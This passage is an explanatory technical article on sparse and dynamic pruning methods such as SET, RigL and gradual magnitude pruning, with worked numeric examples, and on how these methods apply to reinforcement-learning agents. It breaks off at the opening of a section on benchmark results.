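# Pruning neural networks during training: effects on an agent's efficiency, robustness and interpretability

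## What it means to sparsify a network while it learns

Pruning a neural network means deleting some of its connections. The oldest methods train a full network first and prune it afterwards, so that the pruned network needs less memory and computation. Other methods prune during training, and many of them also grow new connections to replace the deleted ones. Researchers have tried these methods on agents, programs that learn by trial and error to play games or control robots. They hope to train agents with less computation and to make them harder to disrupt and easier to understand.

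### Weights, masks and sparsity

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A small network might have three inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. If every input connects to every hidden neuron, and every hidden neuron connects to both outputs, the network has 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A network with all possible connections between neighbouring layers is called dense.

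A hidden neuron multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and adds the products. Under a common rule, the neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4, the output is 0.5 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.5.

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many examples.

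A mask makes a network sparse by holding some of its weights at zero. Each weight has an entry in the mask, which is 1 if the weight is kept and 0 if it is held at zero. *Topology-Aware Revival for Efficient Sparse Training* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the sparse weights as θ ⊙ m, the full set of weights θ multiplied entry by entry by the mask m. Density is the share of weights that remain, ρ = ‖m‖₀ / d, where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and d is the total number of weights. Sparsity is 1 − ρ. For example, a mask that keeps 2 of a network's 20 weights gives a density of 10% and a sparsity of 90%.

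The simplest way to choose which weights to set to zero is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In the neuron above, it would remove −0.1, and the output would change from 1.5 to 1.7. But a weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance. If the second input were 50 instead of 2, the same weight would contribute −5.

Magnitude pruning usually leaves unstructured sparsity, with zeros scattered throughout the weight matrix. Structured sparsity puts the zeros in a regular pattern that hardware can exploit, such as whole blocks. Removing entire neurons is the extreme case, since it leaves a narrower dense network.

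All of this concerns weight sparsity, which does not change from one input to the next. In activation sparsity, many neurons output zero, and which ones do so depends on the input. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only a few of its subnetworks, so most weights are unused for any one input but remain in the model. *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (Liu and Wang, 2023) counts mixture-of-experts models as a kind of dynamic sparse training, whereas the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) puts such per-input routing in a separate class from lasting changes to the model.

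### Skeleton networks and lottery tickets

The idea of pruning networks to make them both faster and easier to understand goes back to 1989, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, reduced small networks to "skeletons" by removing whole neurons. They trained a network until it was accurate enough, removed the least relevant neuron, retrained, and repeated. They measured a neuron's relevance by how much the network's error would grow without it, and estimated this with a gradient to avoid testing every removal in full.

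One of their tasks was a four-bit multiplexer, a logic circuit that passes on one of four input bits according to two control bits. An ordinary network with four hidden neurons failed to learn it in 17 of 100 runs. A network that began with eight hidden neurons and shrank to four never failed, and typically needed slightly less training in total.

Mozer and Smolensky used another toy problem to argue that pruning can make a network easier to understand. In it, the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. Cutting the less relevant of the two hidden neurons would leave a network that follows the first rule and gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. They thought a network that is easier to describe could be worth having even if it no longer behaves quite like the original. Hoefler and colleagues note that early reports of better interpretability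 concerned models with tens to hundreds of weights, and leave open whether the gain carries over to models with millions or billions.

Skeletonization starts from a large network. For a long time, the reason not to train the small one from the start was that pruned architectures ended up less accurate when trained from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) argued that the starting weights caused this problem.

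Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis concerns a dense feed-forward network with random starting weights θ₀. Suppose that, when trained normally, this network reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) at step j, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m, keeping far fewer weights than the original, such that the subnetwork that starts from m ⊙ θ₀ and trains with m fixed reaches its lowest validation loss at some step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. It still has to be trained, since the hypothesis does not claim that the random network already contains a good solution.

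To find tickets, Frankle and Carbin trained the dense network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀, and usually repeated this several times. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. (The paper uses "sparsity" for the share of weights that remains; in the usual sense, these tickets are 79% sparse.) When they kept the masks but randomly chose new starting weights, the subnetworks learned more slowly than the original and soon lost accuracy as more weights were pruned.

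The search takes a lot of computation. If each round removes a fifth of the surviving weights, getting down to 21% of the original weights takes about seven rounds of training. Liu and Wang therefore treat the result as proof that good sparse networks exist, but not as an efficient way to find them. The experiments also used image classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of labelled pictures.

### Three ways to train a sparse network

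Methods that sparsify a network during a single training run fall into three groups, which differ in how many weights are active at the start and whether the mask changes.

Dense-to-sparse training begins with all the weights and removes them gradually. The tiny network would start with 20 active weights and might finish with 10. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to agents. Pruning began a fifth of the way through training and stopped at four fifths, after which the mask stayed fixed. Because the full network exists at the beginning, peak memory is as high as in ordinary training.

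Static sparse training picks the 10 active weights before learning begins. The choice may be random or based on a score computed from the untrained network. Training then changes the values of those 10 weights, but not which weights are active.

In dynamic sparse training the network also has about 10 active weights throughout, but which weights are active changes. The algorithm periodically removes a few, typically the smallest in magnitude, and activates the same number elsewhere. The best-known versions, SET and RigL, differ mainly in how they choose the new connections. A new connection usually starts at zero but can still learn, because its gradient depends on the signal arriving at the connection and the error passed back to it, and neither has to be zero when the weight is.

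The mask therefore changes during learning in both the dense-to-sparse and dynamic sparse regimes, and "dynamic pruning" is a convenient term for both. The literature uses terms less consistently. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "dynamic sparse training" both for the dynamic sparse regime and for every method that changes the network's connections, including one that starts sparse and ends dense.

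### Why agents are a special case

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, describes how an agent learns by acting. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as the joint angles of a robot, and chooses an action. It also receives a reward, a number that rates how well things are going. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the expected return.

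Many agents consist of two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the future reward from taking an action in a given situation. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. As a textbook excerpt on InformIT explains, both learn at the same time, so the actor's progress depends on a critic that is still learning. Some agents, including the DQN system for Atari games, have no separate actor and simply take the action with the highest estimated value.

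The critic has no answer key. Its training target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of what comes next:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The critic, or a slightly older copy of it, produces this estimate. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, quoted in ISIR's lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, calls this bootstrapping. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the estimated value is 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If further training raises the estimate to 20, the target for the same experience becomes 19, whereas in image classification a photograph keeps the same label throughout training.

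The training data also change as the agent learns. Graesser and colleagues describe a closed feedback loop, in which the agent's behaviour determines what data it gathers and the data determine how its behaviour changes. For example, a simulated robot that cannot yet stand mostly generates data about falling over, and it generates data about walking once it has learned to walk.

A pruning decision made early in training might become outdated. Jin and colleagues call a fixed mask an early structural commitment and distrust it for two reasons. First, it is hard to tell which weights will matter when a network has barely begun to learn, whether it is an image classifier or an agent. Second, the data drifts during training, especially for agents. The best subnetwork for an agent that still falls over may not be the best one for walking, and a fixed mask cannot restore a connection that becomes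 useful later. The risk may be smaller for networks that learn from fixed data. Hoefler and colleagues collect several studies in which the important parts of a network emerged early in training and changed little afterwards.

The argument applies better to fixed masks chosen by a score on early data, which can become outdated, than to random ones. A random mask was never fitted to that data, so its only weakness is that nothing corrects an unlucky draw.

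It is also unclear how much the problem matters in practice. In *RLx2* (2022), an agent with a random fixed mask did much worse than one with a changing mask, but the comparison covers only one easy task, balancing a pendulum. *RNM-TD3* (2026) cites Graesser and colleagues as evidence that fixed masks are surprisingly effective for agents, although their benchmark also found changing masks significantly better. Jin and colleagues suspect that rewiring can disrupt learning because it alters the network while the data are already changing. Ma and colleagues add that the trade-off may differ between parts of a single agent, since the critic learns from targets that keep changing, while the actor seems to need stable paths for its gradients.

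### What counts as an improvement

"Efficient" has at least four meanings in this literature. It can mean fewer weights, less arithmetic per training step, a shorter running time on an actual machine, or fewer training samples, which for an agent are steps taken in its environment. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. Scattered zeros reduce the arithmetic in theory, but Liu and Wang note that ordinary graphics processors usually gain little speed from them. They also warn that a sparse network may need more training steps to reach the same accuracy, which can cancel the reduction in arithmetic per step. Memory use does not fall in exact proportion to the number of weights either, because the computer must also store the positions of the remaining weights.

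Robustness is how well performance holds up under a disturbance, such as random noise in an agent's sensors, a small change to its inputs that an attacker designed to do harm, or physical damage to stored weights. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the disturbance, because a network that copes with one kind may fail at another.

Interpretability also depends on the test. A smaller diagram is easier to draw, but it does not necessarily let anyone predict the network's behaviour. Much recent work looks for circuits, small sets of neurons and connections that are supposed to carry out one behaviour. Faithfulness is a harder requirement than giving the same answers as the full model, because the circuit should also work the same way.

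Superposition is one reason pruned networks may be hard to interpret. According to this hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. Removing connections does not by itself separate these concepts. Pruning might separate them, or it might concentrate them in fewer paths.

### Two dense networks for comparison

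A sparse network can naturally be compared with two dense ones, which Liu and Wang call "large dense" and "small dense". The large dense network has the same layer widths as the sparse network but all its connections. The small dense network has narrower layers and about the same number of weights as the sparse network. If the tiny network from above keeps 10 of its 20 weights, its large dense counterpart is the original with all 20. Its small dense counterpart has three inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, which also makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 weights, but the sparse network spreads its 10 weights over four hidden neurons.

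Comparing a sparse network with a full-sized dense one shows what the network lost when its connections were removed. For agents, though, outperforming the dense network can be misleading. Ma and colleagues point out that enlarging an agent's networks often makes it perform worse, so a sparse agent might do better merely because the dense one was too big. A narrower dense network might have done equally well. Comparing the sparse agent with a narrower dense one tests this possibility, but doesn't show whether the sparse agent still falls short of the full-sized one. Good evidence for sparsity itself needs both comparisons, and Graesser and colleagues trained both kinds of dense network for their benchmark.

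Comparing methods at the same final weight count can still be unfair. Dense-to-sparse training starts with the full network, so its final weight count understates what it used. Differences in tuning can also skew the comparison. Graesser and colleagues searched for good training settings separately for each method, except on the Atari games, where a full search would have taken too much compute and they used settings from earlier experiments. The standard dense network was already well tuned for those games, so the Atari results may understate what the sparse agents can do.

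## How the prune-and-regrow algorithms work

A method that changes the mask during training needs rules for how many weights to remove and which ones. To keep the network the same size, it also needs a rule for where to grow replacements. The algorithms in this section remove and regrow individual weights, while structured variants do this with whole blocks or neurons. Designers tested the algorithms in this section mainly on image classifiers, so the accuracies below are for image classifiers unless otherwise noted.

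### Gradual magnitude pruning

Gradual magnitude pruning is the usual form of dense-to-sparse training, and the one Graesser and colleagues applied to agents. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, proposed a schedule for it that follows a cubic curve. Every Δt steps, the program sorts the weights of each layer by absolute value and masks the smallest until the layer reaches sparsity

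s(t) = s_f + (s_i − s_f) · (1 − (t − t₀) / (nΔt))³

Here s_i is the initial sparsity (usually 0), s_f is the final sparsity, t₀ is the step at which pruning begins, and n is the number of prunings, so nΔt is the length of the pruning period.

Suppose a layer of 100,000 weights trains for a million steps, and pruning runs from step 200,000 to step 800,000 with a target sparsity of 90%. Halfway through the pruning period, the expression in brackets is 0.5 and its cube is 0.125, so the sparsity is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.7875.

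| Training step | Sparsity | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0% | 100,000 |
| 350,000 | 52.0% | 47,969 |
| 500,000 | 78.8% | 21,250 |
| 650,000 | 88.6% | 11,406 |
| 800,000 | 90.0% | 10,000 |

Pruning removes more than half of the weights in the first quarter of the period and about 1,400 in the last quarter. Zhu and Gupta chose this schedule because the network has many redundant weights at first and few later.

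The remaining weights keep training between prunings, which gives the network time to recover. While being pruned to 87.5% sparsity, one image classifier lost almost all its accuracy at one point and regained it nearly as fast. Recovery depends on the learning rate, the step size η in the training rule. If η is tiny when pruning happens, the remaining weights cannot adjust enough. Pruning while η is very large is unreliable because the weights have not settled, so their sizes are a poor guide to their importance.

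That classifier reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the dense version and 78.0% at 50% sparsity. Zhu and Gupta also pruned a compact network designed for phones to 0.46 million weights. It reached 61.8%, while a narrower dense network with the same number of weights reached 50.6%. Starting from the largest possible network did not always give the best result. Among their language models, a medium-sized network at 85% sparsity predicted text slightly better than a large one at 95%, although the large one had more weights left. They advise starting with a dense network five to ten times the desired size.

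### SET: random regrowth

Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) starts sparse and keeps the number of weights constant. Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Give each layer a random mask.
2. Train for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
3. Remove a fraction ζ of the positive weights, taking those closest to zero, and do the same for the negative weights.
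4. Add the same number of connections at random empty positions.
5. Repeat from step 2, but skip step 4 after the last epoch.

Their usual value of ζ is 0.3, so the finished network has 30% fewer weights than it had during training.

The tiny network from the previous section can serve as an example. Its first layer has 12 possible connections, from three inputs to four hidden neurons. Suppose six of them are active, with dashes for the inactive ones:

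| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.80 | – | −0.10 | – |
| Input 2 | – | −0.50 | – | 0.30 |
| Input 3 | 0.05 | – | – | −0.90 |

Let ζ be one third. There are three positive weights, and SET removes the smallest, 0.05. Of the three negative weights it removes −0.10. Eight positions are now empty, and SET picks two at random. Say it picks input 1 to neuron 4 and input 3 to neuron 3, and gives them small random starting values:

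| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.12 |
| Input 2 | – | −0.50 | – | 0.30 |
| Input 3 | – | – | −0.07 | −0.90 |

The layer still has six weights. If a new connection is useless, its weight tends to stay small, and a later update will probably remove it. Mocanu and colleagues compare the random additions to mutation and the removals to natural selection. When they removed connections at random instead of those with the smallest weights, accuracy fell sharply, and when they removed the largest weights, the network did no better than guessing.

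A plain fully connected network trained with SET outperformed its dense counterpart on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reaching 74.84% accuracy with about 1% of the weights. In a second CIFAR-10 experiment, only the last layers of an image network were sparse. SET reached 90.02%, a fixed random mask 88.26% and the dense network 87.48%. Since the fixed mask also beat the dense network, some of SET's advantage there came from having fewer weights to overfit with, not from rewiring.

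Graesser and colleagues changed SET slightly for agents. Their version updates the mask after a fixed number of training steps, removes the weights closest to zero regardless of sign, and replaces a shrinking fraction of the weights as training goes on.

### RigL: regrowth by gradient

In a layer with millions of empty positions, most positions picked at random for new connections will be poor choices. RigL, short for "The Rigged Lottery", picks them by gradient instead. A training step of size η on a weight with gradient g lowers the loss by roughly η · g², even if the weight starts at zero, so the positions whose gradients are largest in magnitude give the largest immediate reductions in loss.

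Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, update the mask every ΔT steps. In a layer with N possible weights and sparsity s, RigL replaces

k = f(t) · (1 − s) · N, where f(t) = (α/2) · (1 + cos(πt / T_end))

The fraction f(t) falls from α at the start of training to zero at step T_end. With the default α of 0.3, it starts at 30% and drops to 15% halfway to T_end and about 4% three quarters of the way to T_end. T_end comes roughly three quarters of the way through the training run, and the mask stays fixed from then on.

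Take the same starting layer and suppose f(t) is one third, so that k = 1/3 × 0.5 × 12 = 2. RigL removes the two weights with the smallest absolute values, 0.05 and −0.10. To choose replacements, it uses the gradient at every position for one batch of examples, which might be:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Input 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
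| Input 3 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Among the eight empty positions, the largest absolute gradients are 0.70 (input 1 to neuron 2) and 0.40 (input 2 to neuron 1). RigL activates both and starts them at zero:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.80 | 0 (new) | – | – |
| Input 2 | 0 (new) | −0.50 | – | 0.30 |
| Input 3 | – | – | – | −0.90 |

Adding weights of zero does not change the network's output. If the next batch has the same gradients and η is 0.1, one step moves the new weights to 0.07 and −0.04. RigL can immediately restore a connection it has just removed. The removed connection from input 3 to neuron 1 has a gradient of 0.30, and RigL would have restored it if the gradient had been above 0.40. SET's random choice, the connection from input 1 to neuron 4, has a gradient of only 0.05, so its immediate gain would be about 1/200 of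 the gain from RigL's best choice.

Calculating the gradient at every position takes a lot of compute, but RigL does so only when it updates the mask. At 90% sparsity, the average extra compute stays proportional to the network's density as long as updates are more than ten steps apart. Evci and colleagues updated the mask every 100 steps.

In their main test, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The table gives results at 90% sparsity, with training compute measured in arithmetic operations relative to the dense network.

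| Method | Accuracy | Training arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Small dense network | 68.9% | 0.12 |
| SET | 69.6% | 0.10 |
| RigL | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 73.9% | 0.51 |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 75.7% | 0.52 |
| Full dense network | 76.8% | 1.00 |

When both methods train for the same number of steps, gradual pruning is more accurate than RigL but needs five times as much computation. RigL is more accurate when it trains long enough to use the same amount of computation. However, it did worse than gradual pruning on a language model that predicts text letter by letter. In agents, Graesser and colleagues found little difference between RigL and SET at most sparsities.

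Evci and colleagues also investigated why rewiring helps. They took one network trained with a fixed mask and a better one found by pruning, and looked for a path between them along which the loss stays low. Every path they tried using only the two sparse networks' connections crossed a region of high loss. When they allowed all the dense network's connections, they found a path along which the loss fell almost steadily. A fixed mask can therefore trap a network at a solution that it could escape with other connections. When started from the poor solution, RigL escaped it, while further training with the fixed mask did not.

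### Does the gradient help in choosing what to remove?

If the gradient helps RigL choose new connections, it might also help in choosing old ones to remove. Nowak, Grooten and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them*, compared five ways to score weights for removal. For a weight θ with gradient g, the lowest scores go first:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | \|θ\| |
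| SET | \|θ\|, with positive and negative weights ranked separately |
| MEST | \|θ\| + λ\|g\|, where λ sets the influence of the gradient |
| SNIP | \|θ\| · \|g\| |
| Reciprocal sensitivity | \|θ\| / \|g\| |

SNIP's score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, but the example layer shows how this estimate can go wrong. The weight −0.90 has a gradient of 0.02 and a score of 0.018, while the weight −0.10 has a gradient of 0.20 and a score of 0.020. SNIP would therefore keep −0.10 and remove −0.90, the largest weight in the layer by magnitude, along with 0.05, which scores 0.015. A gradient near zero can mean that training has already brought the weight to a good value. Because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, it can be a poor guide to what happens when a weight goes from −0.90 to zero.

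Nowak and colleagues did about 7,000 training runs on eight combinations of network and dataset, mostly image classifiers, with both random and gradient growth. They also tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet at one density. Most pruning criteria gave similar accuracy. The differences grew at densities of 20% and below, where plain magnitude had the best average rank. SET and MEST were statistically indistinguishable from it, and the other two were clearly worse. Reciprocal sensitivity ranked best at densities above 20%.

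When Nowak and colleagues applied every criterion to the same partly trained network, magnitude and SET chose mostly the same weights to prune, as did MEST in the shallower networks. This overlap explains the similar results. The method of choosing new connections also mattered little in these tests, with random and gradient growth performing almost equally well. That agrees with the small difference found in agents, and suggests that RigL's clear lead over SET on ImageNet depends on the network and the task.

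### DeepR and Top-KAST

DeepR removes a connection when its weight tries to change sign. Bellec, Kappel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Rewiring*, give each connection k a permanent sign s_k, either 1 or −1, and a strength θ_k. The weight is s_k · θ_k while the strength is at least zero. At each step, the strengths of the active connections change by

θ_k ← θ_k − η · ∂E/∂θ_k − ηα + √(2ηT) · ν_k

The first change follows the gradient of the error E. The second pulls every strength towards zero at a rate set by α. The third adds random noise ν_k, scaled by the "temperature" T. If a strength drops below zero, the connection becomes dormant and the algorithm activates a random dormant connection with strength zero in its place, so the number of active connections stays constant.

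The noise keeps the rewiring going even after accuracy has levelled off. Bellec and colleagues prove that the algorithm samples from a probability distribution over weights and connection patterns that favours good solutions. They also argue that constant rewiring lets a network adapt when its task changes over time. That would suit agents, whose data change as they learn, but the paper's main experiments used fixed datasets. On handwritten digits, DeepR reached 96.2% accuracy with 1.3% of the connections. Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Top-KAST*, judge that DeepR performs worse in practice than simpler methods with less theoretical support.

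RigL needs gradients for inactive weights only occasionally, but standard software makes it hard to compute them without storing a full set of gradients. Top-KAST avoids this problem by never computing a full set. It stores a value for every weight but computes the output using only the largest weights in each layer, called the active weights. Some sparse language models use a similar top-k rule. Training updates the active weights and a reserve of the next largest. In a layer of 100 weights, the 10 largest might be active and the next 10 in reserve, while the other 80 are not updated. A reserve weight becomes active when it grows larger than an active one.

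On its own, this rule would favour whichever weights were large at the start. Jayakumar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that shrinks the active and reserve weights but not the rest, so that the rest can enter those groups. The penalty on reserve weights is divided by the density, which makes it stronger, to stop weights of nearly equal size from constantly swapping places.

On ImageNet, Top-KAST did about as well as RigL for the same amount of arithmetic, and better at 98% and 99% sparsity. It still needs the full set of weights, and Jayakumar and colleagues suggest storing them in the CPU's memory. They found that choosing the active weights once every 100 steps worked about as well as choosing them at every step.

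### How many weights get a try

A dense network has many more weights than it needs, and this surplus seems to make training easier. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, argue that a sparse network can get the same benefit over time. It never has many weights at once, but over a whole run it can try most of the positions in the dense network. They call this in-time over-parameterization and measure it by the share of all possible weights that have been active at some point:

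R = (number of different weights active at any time) / (number of possible weights)

The example layer began with 6 of its 12 weights active. Either update removes two weights and adds two that had not been active before, so R rises from 50% to 67% while the density stays at 50%.

A new weight counts as tried only if it gets enough training before the next update. It starts at or near zero, and the algorithm will remove it again unless it outgrows the smallest of the other weights by then. Liu and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a sparse network can match the dense one if the interval between updates is long enough and R is high enough. They give no formula for either threshold, so users have to find both by experiment.

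In their tests with SET, shortening the interval between updates raised R, and accuracy rose with it up to a point, then fell sharply, especially at high sparsity. With updates every 10 or 30 steps, some networks used every possible weight at some point in training but still did much worse than networks with a fixed mask.

Longer training allows both long trials and a high R, but it might also help by itself. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a network for the same extended time but stopped rewiring it after the usual number of epochs. It improved, but performed much worse than the network that continued to rewire. This is their best evidence that continued rewiring helps, because the two runs had the same sparsity and length. Extra training did not improve the dense networks, and made them worse in two of three cases.

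RigL can be adjusted to try more weights by using small batches and waiting 4,000 steps between rounds of pruning and regrowing. With these settings, at 80% sparsity and twice the usual training time, ResNet-50 tried 97% of its possible weights and reached 76.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.8% for the dense network.

A higher R does not always mean higher accuracy. In a smaller classifier at 95% sparsity, R ranged from about 6% to 35% across settings, while accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 93.9%, and the run with the highest R was not the most accurate. Nowak and colleagues likewise got good results with only a few mask updates. One of their networks did very well with an update only about every 16 epochs.

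The argument helps explain how SET and RigL compare. In a small network with a long training time, SET overtook RigL, because RigL kept returning to similar connections and tried fewer weights in total. On ImageNet, RigL stayed ahead, and Liu and colleagues suggest that SET's random growth would take much longer to find the useful weights in such a large network. For an agent, R doesn't account for the possibility that a connection that failed an early trial might be useful later.

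### Dividing the weights among layers

A target of 90% sparsity for a whole network does not determine how sparse each layer should be. The simplest choice is uniform, with the same density everywhere. SET uses a rule named after the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi, who studied random graphs. It makes a layer's density proportional to

(n_in + n_out) / (n_in × n_out)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of neurons on its two sides. Since the layer has n_in × n_out possible connections, the number it actually gets is proportional to n_in + n_out. Large layers therefore end up much sparser than small ones.

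For example, a control network with 17 sensor readings, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and six motor commands has 4,352 + 65,536 + 1,536 = 71,424 possible weights, so a density of 10% allows 7,142. The sums n_in + n_out for the three layers are 273, 512 and 262, or 1,047 in total, which gives 7,142 / 1,047 = 6.82 weights per unit of n_in + n_out. The output layer would get 6.82 × 262 = 1,787 weights, but it has room for only 1,536, so it becomes fully dense. The other two layers share the remaining 5,606 weights at 5,606 / 785 = 7.14 per unit.

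| Layer | Possible weights | Uniform | Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 256 | 4,352 | 435 (10%) | 1,950 (45%) |
| 256 to 256 | 65,536 | 6,554 (10%) | 3,657 (5.6%) |
| 256 to 6 | 1,536 | 154 (10%) | 1,536 (100%) |

Under the uniform rule, each neuron in the first hidden layer has a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) of having no connection to any sensor, so about 43 of the 256 neurons would start with no input. Under the Erdős–Rényi rule, the chance is well below one in a thousand.

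This fits Graesser and colleagues' finding that the Erdős–Rényi rule clearly outperformed the uniform one in agents. They suggest that denser input and output layers let the network make better use of its observations and learned features.

Image networks need a modified rule because their convolutional layers work differently. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image, and it has one kernel for each pair of input and output channels. The Erdős–Rényi-Kernel rule, or ERK, includes the kernel's width w and height h:

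density ∝ (n_in + n_out + w + h) / (n_in × n_out × w × h)

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output channels. With 3 × 3 kernels, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels gets about four times the density of a layer with 256 of each.

ERK makes image networks more accurate but increases the amount of arithmetic they need. A convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position in the image, and the small early layers, which ERK keeps denser, usually process the largest images. For ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, Evci and colleagues found that ERK raised RigL's accuracy from 72.0% to 73.0%, while the arithmetic needed to classify an image rose from 10% to 24% of the dense network's. In a fully connected control network, each weight is used once per input, so the choice of rule does not affect the amount of arithmetic.

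### When connections no longer form paths

In the RigL example above, neuron 3 lost its only incoming weight and gained no new one. Any outgoing weights it has still count towards the budget, but they carry no information about the network's input. A few such losses hardly matter at moderate sparsity, but at extreme sparsity they can disconnect parts of the network from each other.

*When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity* (Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of reachability. A neuron is forward-reachable if a chain of active connections leads to it from an input, and backward-reachable if such a chain leads from it to an output. It is functionally reachable if both are true. A connection is functional if it starts at a forward-reachable neuron and ends at a backward-reachable one, and so lies on a complete path from input to output.

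For random masks they derive approximate formulas. Suppose layer l has n_l neurons and density p_l, and F and B are the expected numbers of forward- and backward-reachable neurons in each layer:

F_l ≈ n_l · (1 − (1 − p_l)^F_{l−1})

functional connections in layer l ≈ p_l · F_{l−1} · B_l

The second formula multiplies F and B, so if half the neurons on each side are reachable, only a quarter of the connections are functional. The formulas closely matched random masks that Pasande and colleagues generated for a four-layer image classifier. With Erdős–Rényi densities, nearly all connections were functional up to a sparsity of about 99.6%, after which the share of functional connections dropped steeply. With uniform densities, the share declined earlier and more gradually.

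Training can make the damage worse, since ordinary updates don't take paths into account. Pasande and colleagues describe this as a problem at sparsities of 99% and above, though with Erdős–Rényi densities the paths survived training almost intact at 99% and 99.5% and began to break at 99.75%. At 99.9%, when connections were removed by magnitude and regrown at random, only 48% of the remaining connections were functional at the end of training with Erdős–Rényi densities, and 19% with uniform densities.

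Their remedy changes how connections are removed and regrown. Guided removal prunes non-functional connections first, then the smallest functional ones. Guided regrowth assigns 99% of the probability to positions that would complete a path from input to output. If no such position exists, it extends either the part of the network reachable from the inputs or the part that leads to the outputs, until the two meet. With these rules, over 98% of connections stayed functional at 99.9% sparsity.

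Guided updates also improved accuracy at 99.9% sparsity. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they reached 14.7%, compared with 8.2% for ordinary updates. At 99% sparsity, both reached about 25%. Keeping the paths intact therefore recovered a good part of the accuracy lost by going from 99% to 99.9% sparsity, but not all of it.

Pasande and colleagues also compared guided updates with gradient regrowth in MLP-Mixer, a different image network. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top three guesses.

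| Sparsity | Random regrowth | Gradient regrowth | Guided random regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68.7% | 71.9% | 68.1% |
| 99.9% | 45.8% | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| 99.95% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 47.7% |
| 99.99% | 4.2% | 13.3% | 13.6% |

Gradient regrowth was best up to 99.9% sparsity, and guidance was clearly better only at 99.95%. Few applications need a large image network that sparse.

But the networks that control simulated robots are much smaller, so their paths should break sooner. For the control network above at 99% sparsity with Erdős–Rényi densities, the formulas predict that before training begins, about half of the neurons in the second hidden layer are forward-reachable, about half are backward-reachable, and only about 27% are both.

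## Benchmark results: sparse agents against dense agents

Most studies of sparse agents propose a training method, run it on standard tasks and compare its return with that of an ordinary dense agent. The tasks are usually Atari games or controlling robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid are MuJoCo robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward, and Humanoid is the most complex. Chance strongly affects results in reinforcement learning, so researchers repeat each run with several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices, and average the results.

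### Half the weights and faster learning

Sokar, Mocanu and colleagues (2021) introduced dynamic sparse training for agents in *Dynamic Sparse Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built SET into TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that uses the lower of two critics' estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate future reward. Their program replaces 5% of the connections every 1,000 training steps.

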